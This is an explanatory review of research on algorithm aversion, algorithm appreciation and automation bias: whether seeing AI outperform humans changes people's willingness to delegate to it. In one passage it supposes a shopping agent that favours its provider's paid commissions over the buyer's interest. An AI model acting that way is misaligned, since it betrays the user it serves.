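# Does seeing AI outperform humans change willingness to cede control to it?

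## What "ceding control" means and how it is measured

Ceding control to artificial intelligence (AI) means letting an AI system determine an outcome that a person would otherwise determine. The system may be a statistical formula, a cockpit warning aid or a language model that books flights. People may cede a little control, as when they adjust an estimate after seeing the system's, or a lot, as when they let it reject benefit claims. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have studied for decades when people cede control, and much of their work bears on whether seeing AI outperform humans makes people more willing to do so.

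Some evidence suggests that seeing AI outperform humans makes people more willing to cede control to it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who believed more strongly in an AI's accuracy were more likely to leave decisions to it. But a capability demonstration, meaning anything that shows or tells people how well an AI performs, can have effects other than raising this belief. A record long enough to be convincing will usually include mistakes, and Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had watched a forecasting model err were less willing to bet on it, even after seeing it beat a human. A demonstration can also provoke the people who are outperformed. When the psychologist Paul Meehl reported in 1954 that simple formulas predicted better than experts did, the experts reacted with scepticism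 and, by Daniel Kahneman's later account, hostility. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, trace the common belief that people distrust algorithms to this episode, and note that no one tested that belief for decades.

Two meta-analyses do not settle the question. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), which covers 440 results from 76,142 participants, finds a small average aversion to AI among consumers, 0.21 standard deviations, and argues that this resistance is often an artifact of how researchers study it. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) covers more than 160 studies and 80,000 participants. According to MIT Sloan's summary, people preferred AI where it seemed more capable than humans and the task did not call for a personal approach. But the capability ratings came from coders who scored each study's setting, so the result compares tasks and does not show how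 one person's willingness to cede control of a given task changes after seeing evidence of the AI's ability.

### Four degrees of ceding control

The mildest form is advice taking, in which a person revises an answer towards the AI's but keeps the final decision. For example, someone plans to ask $4,000 for a used car, reads a chatbot's estimate of $5,000 and lists the car at $4,500. Delegation means handing over a task before seeing what the AI will do with it, as when a traveller tells an AI agent to rebook a flight and learns the new departure time afterwards. Decision authority is a standing right to make decisions that bind people, including people who never chose the system. A benefits office that lets software approve and reject claims gives it this authority over every claimant. Acceptance of replacement is the belief that a role no longer needs a human. A parent might conclude that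 a school no longer needs maths teachers because software explains the subject better, and may believe this without having used the software.

The evidence so far suggests that growing more impressed with AI does not very reliably lead people to cede more control to it.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared advice with delegation, using the same language model for both. The 243 participants played three bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that each player valued differently. The model, which outperformed human traders at this game, served as an Advisor that proposed moves, a Coach that commented on a player's own proposal, or a Delegate that moved on the player's behalf. Players preferred the Advisor (44%) to the Delegate (19%). But only access to the Delegate significantly raised the group's total gains, because players with an Advisor or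 a Coach altered or ignored many of the model's good proposals.

Even when people trust an AI highly, they usually don't delegate to it fully. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) had 56 people, nearly all with a background in computer science or engineering, inspect an AI's answers to questions about short videos. After each answer, participants rated their trust from 0 to 4 and said whether, for a similar task in future, they would reject the AI's help, use it and verify, or delegate fully. Trust strongly predicted the choice. But in the 217 trials with a trust rating of 3 or 4, participants chose to delegate fully in only 45, to verify in 146 and to reject the AI's help in 26, so about 79% of high-trust trials left a human in control. The sample was small and unusual, and the choices were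 about a hypothetical task, but there is no obvious reason to expect technically trained people to be overly cautious.

People also hand over some parts of a task and keep others. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults about 45 everyday tasks, with separate questions on how much of the task an AI should do, how much collaboration it needed and how far the AI should lead. Respondents wanted the AI to do the whole task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%. How much collaboration they thought a task needed was not independently related to how much of it they wanted automated. One respondent was happy for an AI to find and coordinate appointment times but wanted to keep the final decision, so the AI would have to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

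How much the final say matters depends on the decision. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to choose between an algorithm and a human expert on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). They varied the result each one promised and whether it gave advice or made the decision. The averages below show how preference for the algorithm changed when its own offer improved.

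| Scenario | Better result promised | User keeps the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Investing (21% return instead of 3%) | 2.57 → 4.97 | 3.49 → 3.99 |
| Dating (95% match accuracy instead of 75%) | 2.89 → 4.19 | 2.66 → 4.36 |

For investments, performance mattered far more than control, and in a version with real money, control had no detectable effect. For dates, control mattered somewhat more than a twenty-point gain in accuracy. The size of the offers may explain part of this contrast, since a sevenfold return is a very large incentive to give up a veto. Still, the contrast shows that the same claim of superiority can lead people to delegate one kind of decision but only take advice on another.

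Willingness to cede control depends on how much is ceded, because a better record only lowers the expected number of mistakes. It does not settle who will catch the remaining ones, who answers for them, or how the people affected can appeal. Those questions hardly arise for advice, which people can ignore, but they are the main issues when software decides claims or when the people who used to do the job are gone.

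### Aversion, appreciation and automation bias

Most of this literature concerns three named effects. Each comes from a different kind of experiment, and the same person can show all three, even though they seem to conflict.

Algorithm aversion is choosing a human over an algorithm that performs as well or better. The term comes from studies in which participants stake money on either a human's or an algorithm's forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues give the example of a driver who dismisses their own bad detour but loses confidence in a GPS that makes the same error. Their claim is about how people react to seeing an algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues observe that later writers often cite the work as proof of a general dislike of algorithms, although participants who had not seen either one perform picked the algorithm more often than the human. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An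 Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, note that people also apply the term where nobody knows which performs better, or even where humans do. The preference looks like a mistake only when the algorithm is better.

Algorithm appreciation is giving more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm than to the same advice labelled as coming from a person. In the first experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed somebody's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and could then revise their guess. Those told that the number came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it on average, while those told that it came from other people moved 30%. (Both labels were truthful, since the number was an average of earlier participants' guesses.) Participants saw no track record, so the finding concerns what people assume about algorithms before any demonstration. It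 is consistent with the finding that people turn away from algorithms after seeing them make errors.

Automation bias is following an automated system's output, or its silence, instead of checking the evidence. The concept comes from simulator studies in which people monitor instruments with a mostly reliable aid. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied it in pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits (*Automation Bias*), and Skitka reports a simplified version with 80 students (*Automation*). Half of the students had an aid that announced events needing a response. It failed to announce six events out of 100 and gave a wrong instruction six times. The experimenters told participants that the aid was fallible but the gauges were always right. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it, and followed 3.92 of the six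 wrong instructions.

Students with the aid in that experiment estimated its reliability at about 81%, when it was actually 94%. They followed it without thinking it especially good, which complicates the usual story of blind faith. They also did better overall than students without it, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. The aid improved their performance on ordinary events but worsened it on the events where a human check was supposed to matter. For this reason, *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) treats the bias as a threat to people's ability to control AI systems, not just a source of error.

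### The measures

For advice taking, the standard measure is the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a person first answers 40, the AI advises 60, and the person settles on 50. The weight on the advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 10/20 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. The measure captures small movements that a yes-or-no choice would miss, but it is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. People typically move only about 30% of the way toward advice, including advice from humans, a habit researchers call egocentric discounting. A low weight on an AI's advice is therefore weak evidence of distrust in AI without a human adviser for comparison.

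The incentivised choice comes closer to delegation. Before seeing any answers, participants choose whether the AI's or a human's will determine their bonus. The bonus gives them a reason to choose the forecaster they think is better. But the human is often the participant, and Logg and colleagues argue that such a choice cannot distinguish too little trust in the algorithm from too much trust in oneself. People can also stick with an intuition while admitting that another judgment is more likely to be right. Because the choice is all or nothing, the number of people who switch to or from the AI may not show how much their confidence in it has changed.

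Researchers use attitude scales, usually with five or seven points, to ask people directly how much they trust an AI or whether they would want it to decide. These scales are the cheapest instrument and often the only one available for studying decision authority and replacement, since researchers cannot put an algorithm in charge of parole for an experiment. However, people's answers may not match their behavior. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found that a stated preference for one source of advice did not predict whether or how people used it.

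### What people see

"Seeing AI outperform humans" covers several different experiences. The most limited is being told how accurate the AI is, as with the 95% in the dating scenario. This takes no effort from the audience and shows them no errors. Such claims can still influence people, at least when they are weighing advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets, mostly on human advisers, and found that people gave advice an average weight of 32%, 37% and 48% when the adviser's description suggested low, neutral and high quality, respectively.

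Performance feedback shows people the AI's answers next to the true outcomes. This is better evidence than a claim about the AI's accuracy, but it also shows them each mistake. A forecasting model that is off by fifteen points on one student looks bad at that moment, even if its average error is small.

People shown samples of an AI's output judge them without an answer key. Sometimes they know enough to do this well. Participants in Chiatti and colleagues' study had just watched the video in question, and those in groups that received deliberately wrong answers were less inclined to delegate, though the groups were small and the assignment was not fully random. Readers have much less to go on when judging a legal opinion or moral advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people who agree with an AI's conclusion examine its reasoning less closely, so a sample can increase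 people's confidence in the AI just because they agree with it.

Being subject to an AI's decisions is different again. Sunstein and Gaffe discuss bail, tax and immigration as areas where officials use algorithms or may come to use them. A defendant whom an algorithm keeps in jail sees one decision, has a strong interest in it, and does not find out what a human judge would have done. Even if the system were more accurate than any judge, the defendant could not tell. Laboratory findings based on performance feedback may therefore transfer poorly to people subject to such a system.

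### When handing over is the right choice

Calling any of this behaviour a mistake requires a benchmark. The simplest is to delegate when the AI's expected result is better than the alternative, after accounting for the drawbacks of handing over. If an AI answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and a person answers 70, a person who must choose one source for all of them should choose the AI. A person who can review each answer first can do better. Correcting half of the AI's 20 errors, without spoiling any right answers, gives 90. This is calibrated reliance, which means following the AI whenever it is more likely to be right than the alternative, and not otherwise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes two kinds of departure from it, over-reliance (following incorrect advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice).

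For numerical advice the benchmark is a weight. Bailey and colleagues treat 0.5 as rational, which fits an adviser about as good as oneself. More generally, if both parties' errors are independent and neither leans systematically high or low, the best weight on the advice is

w = s² / (s² + a²)

where s is the typical size (standard deviation) of one's own errors and a that of the adviser's. Equal skill gives 0.5. An AI whose errors are typically half as large deserves a weight of 0.8. So a convincing demonstration of superiority ought to move people well past the midpoint, and an average weight of 0.45 that would look respectable for a peer's advice would be too low for a clearly better forecaster's.

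The benchmark has limits because some people value making a choice for its own sake. Sunstein and Gaffe list this desire for agency among the sources of aversion, along with moral qualms about machine judgment. Someone who enjoys planning their own holiday has not made an error by doing so, even if an agent would have planned it slightly better.

A more serious limit is that a good record is evidence of competence, which is only part of what makes a system trustworthy. Chiatti and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a property of the system and how someone deploys it, from trust, the user's perception of that property, and delegation, the actual transfer of control. Wheeler and colleagues point out that an agent may be good at its task and still put its provider's commercial goals ahead of the user's. For example, a shopping agent that found the lowest price in 98 out of 100 tests has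 shown that it can search, but its record doesn't show what it will recommend once some shops pay its provider a commission, unless the tests included such cases and someone scored them from the buyer's side.

It is harder to settle whose interests count when a system has decision authority, because the person who relies on it is no longer the person bound by its decisions. If an algorithm predicts better than judges which defendants will flee, it has outperformed them at a goal that officials chose, and a defendant can accept that the algorithm is more accurate but still object to the goal.

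## Choosing a forecasting model after watching it beat people

In five experiments reported in 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people became less willing to bet on a forecasting model after watching it make mistakes, even if it beat a human.

### The experiments

In the first experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers at a business school. They read a few facts about real past students, such as test scores and interview ratings, and estimated as a percentile how successful each had been compared with classmates. The experimenters told them that "thoughtful analysts" had built a statistical model from the records of hundreds of students, and that it used the same facts. Participants then had one of four experiences, assigned at random:

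- Some made 15 practice forecasts and, after each one, saw their own estimate, the model's estimate and the student's true percentile.
- Some made 15 practice forecasts but saw only their own estimates and the true percentiles.
- Some saw only the model's estimates for 15 students and the true percentiles.
- Some skipped the practice round and saw nothing.

The next stage had ten forecasts, each worth $1 if it fell within 5 percentiles of the truth. Before starting, participants had to choose whether the model's estimates or their own would count for all ten, so choosing the model meant delegating fully.

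The other experiments varied the incentives, the task and the human competitor. Another 206 people, who all saw both sets of practice forecasts, did the admissions task under three different bonus rules. In two online experiments, 410 and 1,036 people ranked US states from 1 to 50 by number of departing airline passengers. They had ten practice forecasts and one paid forecast, which earned $1 if exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error. In the last experiment, 354 people did the admissions task but chose between the model and a participant from the first experiment, whose practice record they could see.

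The model beat participants in all five experiments, though its admissions forecasts weren't good. In the first experiment's practice round, it missed by 23.1 percentiles on average, and participants missed by 26.7. Answering "50" for every student would give an average miss of about 25, slightly worse than the model and slightly better than the participants. In the paid round, the model's estimates would have earned $1.78 of a possible $10, and the participants' own estimates $1.38. The airline model had a much clearer advantage. In the practice round of the larger airline experiment, it missed by 4.4 ranks, and participants missed by 8.3.

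### What people chose

The original article shows people's choices only in a chart, so the counts come from two re-analyses of the public data. *An example data analysis* covers the first admissions experiment, and *Reproducing the original findings* covers the larger airline experiment. The table also shows participants' average confidence in the model's forecasts and in their own, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot).

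| Practice forecasts seen | Admissions: chose the model | Admissions: confidence in model / self | Airlines: chose the model | Airlines: confidence in model / self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59 of 91 (65%) | 3.04 / 2.70 | 145 of 267 (54%) | 3.75 / 2.92 |
| Only their own | 57 of 90 (63%) | 3.17 / 2.47 | 157 of 261 (60%) | 3.61 / 2.78 |
| Only the model's | 23 of 90 (26%) | 2.49 / 2.60 | 111 of 253 (44%) | 3.34 / 2.83 |
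| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 2.63 / 2.66 | 106 of 255 (42%) | 3.36 / 2.90 |

The cleanest comparison sets people who saw both their own results and the model's against people who saw only their own. Both groups had practised the task and knew how badly they had done, so they differed only in whether they had seen the model's forecasts. Seeing those forecasts cut the share who chose the model by 40 percentage points in the admissions task and by just under 19 in the airline task.

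Across the five experiments, 610 of the 741 people who saw both records saw the model win. The rest did not, because luck matters over ten or fifteen forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues do not list the choices of those who saw the model win, but their reported test statistics are enough to calculate them. In the first admissions experiment, 19 of the 61 people who saw the model beat them chose it (31%), compared with 2 of the 29 who did not see it win (7%). In the larger airline experiment, the figures were 103 of 230 (45%) and 3 of 25 (12%).

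So participants were about four times as likely to choose the model if it had beaten them, although chance and their own skill, not the experimenters, determined which result they saw. But even those who saw it win chose it less often than people who had never seen it forecast, of whom 64% chose it in the admissions task and 57% in the airline task. Watching the model made people more willing to choose it by showing most of them that it was better than they were, but it reduced their willingness by more, because everyone also saw how often the model was wrong.

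The results of the other experiments were mostly similar. In the smaller airline experiment, people who saw both records were significantly less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform (p = 0.03), but the difference was not significant when the comparison included only those who had seen it win (p = 0.11). When the human competitor was a stranger, the difference was significant even among people who had seen the model win (p = 0.02), so pride in one's own forecasts cannot be the whole explanation. Pride may still play a part, since people were generally more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves.

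The experiment with three bonus rules shows that willingness to delegate can change while opinions of the model stay the same. Some participants earned $1 for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, a much easier target than the 5 percentiles required of another group. They were less likely to choose the model than people paid by average error, and probably less likely than the 5-percentile group, though that difference was borderline. They had about as much confidence in the model as other participants did (2.84 against 2.73) but more confidence in themselves (3.20 against 2.67).

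Most of the people who had seen nothing but the experimenters' flattering description of the model chose it, giving up control of their whole bonus. This fits with the extra weight people give to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm. Prahl and Van Swol's *Understanding algorithm aversion* is also consistent with this, as it did not find that people generally use human advice more than automated advice. The description was itself a mild demonstration of capability that showed no mistakes. The experiments therefore compare being told that a model is good with watching it work, and people delegated more when they were told.

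### Why watching lowered confidence

Dietvorst and colleagues propose that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. The confidence ratings fit this account. In all four experiments that varied what people saw, watching the model significantly lowered confidence in it. Watching the human significantly lowered confidence in that person only when they were a stranger, even though the human made larger errors than the model. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate variable, lower confidence in the model helped explain why fewer people chose it, while changes in confidence in the human did not.

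However, none of these experiments showed people a human and an algorithm making the same mistake. People also started with more confidence in the model, so their confidence in it had further to fall. In the admissions task, people who had not seen the model perform trusted it more than themselves, while people who had seen it trusted both about equally. Most people still chose the human, because most of those who were equally confident in both bet on the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. Equal confidence does not seem to be enough reason for people to hand over a decision.

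A rival explanation is that people expected the model to be nearly perfect and learned that it was not. The larger airline experiment offers some support for this. People who had seen nothing expected the model to rank 30.4 of the 50 states exactly right, when the true figure was 6.0. Those who had watched the model lowered their estimate to between 15 and 16, which was still far too high.

But disappointed expectations can't be the whole explanation, because people had overestimated themselves too. Those who had seen nothing expected to get 16.7 states exactly right, and those who had practised expected between 8 and 9, while the true figure for humans was 2.2. Estimates for the model and for themselves had therefore both roughly halved. People who had seen both records still expected the model to be exactly right nearly twice as often as they would be, and put its average error at 6.5 ranks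 and their own at 8.3, yet 58% of them bet on themselves. In the smaller airline experiment, people who had watched the model also said it performed about as well as they had expected.

Dietvorst and colleagues tested the role of perfection more directly by looking only at people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Among them, watching the model still reduced the share who chose it from 63% to 55%. This 8-point gap is a little over half the overall gap, so mistaken hopes of perfection may account for some of the effect but probably not all. The estimate is rough because participants reported these beliefs after making their choice and may have adjusted them to fit it.

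People may also have thought that they could correct their mistakes and the model could not. Participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and at improving with practice. They were right that a fixed formula doesn't learn, but this was a bad reason to rely on their own forecasts here, because the paid rounds gave no feedback to learn from.

### Letting people adjust the forecasts

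If people dislike being stuck with a model's mistakes, they might accept the model more readily if they could correct it a little. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a 2018 follow-up by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, tested this idea. In the first experiment, 288 people predicted high-school students' scores on a maths test, again as percentiles. They learned that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and chose whether to use it for 20 paid forecasts. When they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 32% chose it. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts completely, 73% did.

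The same pattern appeared among 1,040 people doing the airline task online. There, 47% chose the model when it was fixed, 75% when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 5 ranks, and 77% when they could overrule it on 10 forecasts. People who could make only small adjustments made smaller errors than people who could overrule the model. Those who could overrule it did no better than people offered the fixed model, partly because some of them made large, harmful changes.

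The researchers then tested smaller adjustments with 816 online participants and the maths-test task. The fixed model was chosen by 47%, while 71%, 71% and 68% chose a model they could adjust by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles, respectively. A change of 2 percentiles can do very little for a forecast that is typically off by 17.5, and people allowed that much moved forecasts by only 1.3 on average. It seems likely that people valued having any say at all, because if they had wanted control only to fix errors, the larger limits should have been clearly more popular.

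In these three experiments, people learned the model's average error but did not see its individual mistakes. A fourth experiment, with 818 people, was closer to the original problem. Participants made ten forecasts by an assigned method, learned their average error and earnings, and then chose a method for ten more. After seeing their results, people who had been forced to use the model unchanged became less satisfied with their method, while those who had been able to adjust it did not, although their results were no better. For the next round, 30% of the people who had been able to adjust the model chose to rely on it entirely, compared with 12% of those who had not. The most popular choice in every group was to use the model with adjustments.

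So having a little control at the start made some people willing to give it all up later. In the second round of this task, people who chose limited adjustments were about as accurate as those who chose the model alone, missing by 17.9 percentiles on average compared with 18.2. People who chose to adjust freely missed by 20.3, and those who relied on their own forecasts missed by 24.5. Participants picked their own methods, so some of these differences may reflect differences between the people who chose each method.

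### Attempts to replicate the results

Dietvorst and colleagues ran their larger airline experiment as a direct replication of the smaller one because they had seen weaker results in similar earlier studies. The 2015 paper had been cited 1,359 times by February 2023, according to *Selecting a study for replication*, a chapter of teaching material. But according to *Replication report resources*, from the same course, the only published replication is Jung and Seiter's 2021 repeat of the larger airline experiment, which found an effect of similar size. In that replication, 67% of people who had seen no forecasts chose the model, compared with 47% of those who had seen both records. The original figures were 54% and 42%. The admissions experiments, which produced the most dramatic result, seem to have no published independent replication.

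*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) also found that people were more likely to choose a model if they could adjust its forecasts. In this preregistered conceptual replication, which tested the same idea with a different task, 280 participants predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time of day, with help from a model that was off by about 80 bikes on average. Of the participants who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% of those who could not adjust them.

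Bohlen and colleagues also showed half of the participants graphs of how the model used each piece of information. The graphs had no significant effect on whether people chose the model (63.9% did with the graphs and 60.2% without). They may still have helped slightly, since the researchers calculate that they would have needed well over a thousand participants to detect an effect as small as the one the graphs seemed to have on accuracy. But there is little sign that explaining how a model works can replace giving people some control over it.

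Some people also benefited from having control. In this experiment, 68 participants made more accurate forecasts than the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions. Changing the model's forecasts was good judgment for them, which is a reason not to count every departure from an algorithm as aversion.

### Systems that improve and errors that seem normal

The model in the 2015 experiments never improved, and participants had little time to get used to it, both of which may matter. An online experiment with money at stake compared human and algorithmic advisers that made errors. People relied equally on the two when both were unfamiliar, but not once they were familiar. The effect of familiarity was offset when people saw that an adviser could learn. This supports the idea that people react badly to an algorithm's mistakes partly because they expect it to repeat them.

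People can also become less averse to an algorithm, given enough feedback. In *Reducing algorithm aversion through experience* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2021), participants predicted in each of 40 rounds whether a share price would rise or fall, with help from an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. They saw the outcome after every round and had a clear financial incentive. Over time they judged their own ability more accurately, and their aversion to the algorithm fell. Dietvorst and colleagues found that feedback increased aversion, but their participants had only 10 or 15 rounds before making a single choice, and a forecast that misses by 23 percentiles is harder to appreciate than a record of being right seven times in ten. People may mostly notice the system's mistakes in a short demonstration and need a longer one to see how many they make themselves.

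How bad a mistake looks also depends on who normally does the job. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, gave 594 people a fictional story about college admissions. Either a human officer or an algorithm had failed to spot 16 of 30 students who would not graduate. Both made the same error, so this design tests for a double standard more directly than the 2015 experiments do. The researchers also varied which of the two was conventional, saying that the college had used it for ten years, about 85% of colleges used it and the admissions system depended on it.

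When humans were the convention, participants rated the algorithm's error as more serious and worrying than the human's, at 5.01 against 4.23 on a scale from 1 to 6. When algorithms were the convention, the gap narrowed to 4.91 against 4.60. The effect on recommendations for the future was much larger:

| Conventional choice | Still recommended humans after a human's error | Still recommended algorithms after an algorithm's error |
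|---|---|---|
| Humans | 55.5% | 10.8% |
| Algorithms | 18.0% | 19.3% |

When using humans was the convention, people forgave the human and dropped the algorithm, but when using algorithms was the convention, they turned against whichever one had made the error. In a second experiment, 605 people read about a human or an algorithm that had missed faulty loudspeakers, and the gap between how seriously they took human and algorithmic errors narrowed similarly. The stories were hypothetical and no money was at stake. They also presented long use, popularity and dependence together, so it is unclear which of these mattered. Still, the results suggest that some of the hostility to algorithmic errors is a preference for the usual way of doing things, and that this hostility should weaken as AI becomes the usual way.

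### From a statistical model to present AI

The 2015 experiments used a simple formula that produced one number per case and was often visibly wrong. They are the best guide to modern systems used under similar conditions, such as an AI that forecasts sales or hospital admissions for users who soon see the actual results. In such cases, people may not delegate to an AI that is only modestly better than humans, especially if they have just seen it make a run of errors and have to give up control completely.

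The results are much less informative about AI that beats people by a wide margin. Dietvorst and colleagues assumed that a large enough advantage would outweigh the effect of seeing errors, but did not test how large it would have to be. They thought the question was not urgent because algorithms rarely beat human forecasters by more than theirs did, but it is more urgent now that AI systems are far better than people at some tasks. A system that is almost always right may make no visible mistakes in a demonstration. The researchers' example is the statistician Nate Silver, whose model predicted all 50 states correctly in the 2012 US presidential election and won over many commentators. They doubted that such enthusiasm would extend to less perfect algorithms.

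Many current uses of AI also lack the feedback that put people off the model in 2015, when they saw the true answer next to every forecast. Someone who asks a language model to summarise a contract may never find out about an error. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they do not see. If they are right, people may cede more control to a chatbot than to a forecasting model with the same error rate, because the chatbot's errors are harder to notice.

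The results are even harder to apply to conversational AI. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that earlier experiments limited advice to fixed formats, such as a yes-or-no cue or a static explanation. A long conversation gives people more evidence of how competent a system is, but it also lets the system persuade them with rhetoric or appeals to authority. The same paper notes that in several experiments people relied more on systems they observed to be more accurate, which is consistent with the greater appeal of a winning model in 2015.

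The adjustment experiments may apply more widely, because most people already use language models in ways that let them edit a draft or ignore a suggestion. Participants were most willing to use an imperfect forecasting model when they could do the same with its forecasts. An AI agent that sends the email or places the order itself is closer to the model that participants had to use unchanged or not at all. Letting users make small changes before the agent acts could make them much more willing to use it, but a change as small as 2 percentiles would leave nearly all of the outcome to the AI.

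## Whose advice people say they want and whose advice they use

Most people in the 2015 forecasting experiments were willing to bet on the statistical model if they had not seen it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues studied this initial willingness more closely and found that people preferred advice labelled as coming from an algorithm, both when guessing a stranger's weight and in other tasks.

### The same advice with different labels

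In one experiment, participants forecast where ten songs would rank on that week's Billboard Hot 100. Others predicted how attractive and funny someone would find a possible date and how much they would enjoy dinner together. The researchers included this matchmaking task because it was the most subjective one they could think of. The table shows the average weight people put on the same advice under each label.

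| Task | Participants | Labelled as from an algorithm | Labelled as from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Song rankings | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Weight again, at a university | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Age | 671 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

In the song task, one group read that the number they saw combined the forecasts of 275 participants. The other group read only that an algorithm had estimated it. So people gave more weight to an algorithm they knew nothing about than to the combined forecasts of 275 people, although the number was the same.

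Logg and colleagues showed the matchmaking materials to 119 researchers, recruited mostly through the mailing list of a professional society for the study of judgment, and asked them to predict the result. Accurate predictions earned them a better chance at a $100 bonus. On average, the researchers expected people to give human advice 0.14 more weight than algorithmic advice. In fact, people gave algorithmic advice more weight, by almost as much. Senior researchers' predictions were no more accurate than graduate students'.

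Although people favoured the algorithm, they underused its advice more than they underused the human's. Participants in the age task learned that the human advice came from one person picked at random from a pool of 314, while the algorithm drew on the estimates of all 314. If everyone's guesses are independent and about equally good, the average of 314 guesses has 1/314 of the error variance of a single guess, so the best weight to give it when combining it with one's own guess is 314/315, or almost 1. (A bias that everyone shares barely changes this, because adding one's own biased guess doesn't remove it.) The best weight on one other person's guess is 0.5. The weights people used fell short of these by about 0.66 for the algorithm and 0.26 for the human.

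### Oneself as the rival, and experts as the judges

The preference for algorithms shrank when the alternative was the participant's own judgment. Logg and colleagues gave 403 people the airline task from the 2015 experiments, without any practice forecasts, and asked whose estimate should determine their bonus. Eighty-eight percent chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, and 66% chose it over their own.

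Both groups were about equally confident in the algorithm, with average ratings of 3.80 and 3.72. They differed in their confidence in the human estimate, which people rated at 2.86 when it was their own and 2.53 when it was another participant's. This supports Logg and colleagues' argument that overconfidence may have inflated earlier findings of algorithm aversion. But participants rated the algorithm well above themselves, and a third still bet on their own estimate, so some people probably want to rely on themselves even when they don't expect to do better.

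In one study, 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public each made one weight estimate and three forecasts, about Tesla's car sales, sanctions in response to a cyberattack, and whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. Members of the public relied more on algorithmic advice than on human advice. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the roughly 30% that people usually give advice.

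This made the professionals' forecasts somewhat less accurate. The two groups forecast about equally well with human advice, but the public did better with algorithmic advice. The comparison is imperfect because the groups differed in more than expertise (67 of the 70 professionals were men, for example) and it covered only three forecasts. One of the three pieces of advice was also badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to sanctions that did happen. Still, the people with the most relevant experience benefited least from the algorithm's advice. If that holds elsewhere, a demonstration that AI outperforms humans would have to overcome the most resistance among the professionals whose jobs AI is meant to support.

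### Medical AI and the effect of stated accuracy

A doctor is a stronger alternative to AI than a fellow participant is, and research on medical AI has often found that people resist it. In the best-known paper, *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge attributed much of this resistance to "uniqueness neglect", the concern that a machine will overlook what is unusual about one's own case.

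Researchers disagreed about whether people would also resist a medical AI that was better than a doctor. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) argued in *Algorithm aversion is too often presented as though it were non-compensatory* that the 2019 experiments showed resistance only when the AI and the human were equally accurate. In a compensatory choice, a large enough advantage can make up for a disadvantage. Suppose a patient would give up about 3 percentage points of accuracy to avoid being diagnosed by AI. If a doctor and an AI are both right 85% of the time, the patient chooses the doctor, and a researcher records resistance to AI. If the AI is instead right 90% of the time, the same patient chooses the AI. A patient making a non-compensatory choice would pick the doctor however accurate the AI became.

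Whether these two patients can be told apart depends on the design of each experiment. In the first of the 2019 experiments, each participant learned about only one adviser, either a human or an AI, and the stated accuracy of the two was always equal. In another, people responded to only 7 of the 18 possible combinations of features, which was enough to estimate the average effect of accuracy but not to compare a superior AI directly with an inferior human. A set of three experiments did allow that comparison, and according to Pezzo and Beckstead, accuracy had a strong effect in them and people embraced the AI when it was better than the human.

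Longoni and colleagues replied that they had never thought the choice was non-compensatory, and that it was obvious to them that superior accuracy would offset the aversion. The two sides therefore agreed on the data and disagreed mostly about how it was presented. That presentation affected how later articles described the finding. Pezzo and Beckstead knew of more than 25 articles that cited the 2019 paper, and none mentioned that the resistance appeared only at equal accuracy. A few cited it as evidence that people reject AI even when it is more accurate.

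Pezzo and Beckstead also had a good reason to deny that the effect of accuracy was obvious, because uniqueness neglect gives people grounds to discount an AI's record. Someone might accept that an AI diagnosed 90% of past patients correctly and still think, "I'm not like those patients." For that person, the record is weak evidence about their own case, and a larger accuracy gap may not persuade them. Telling people that an AI is more accurate should therefore work best when they see their case as typical. It should work less well for patients with rare conditions or complicated histories, whose doubts may be well founded if the AI learned from few people like them.

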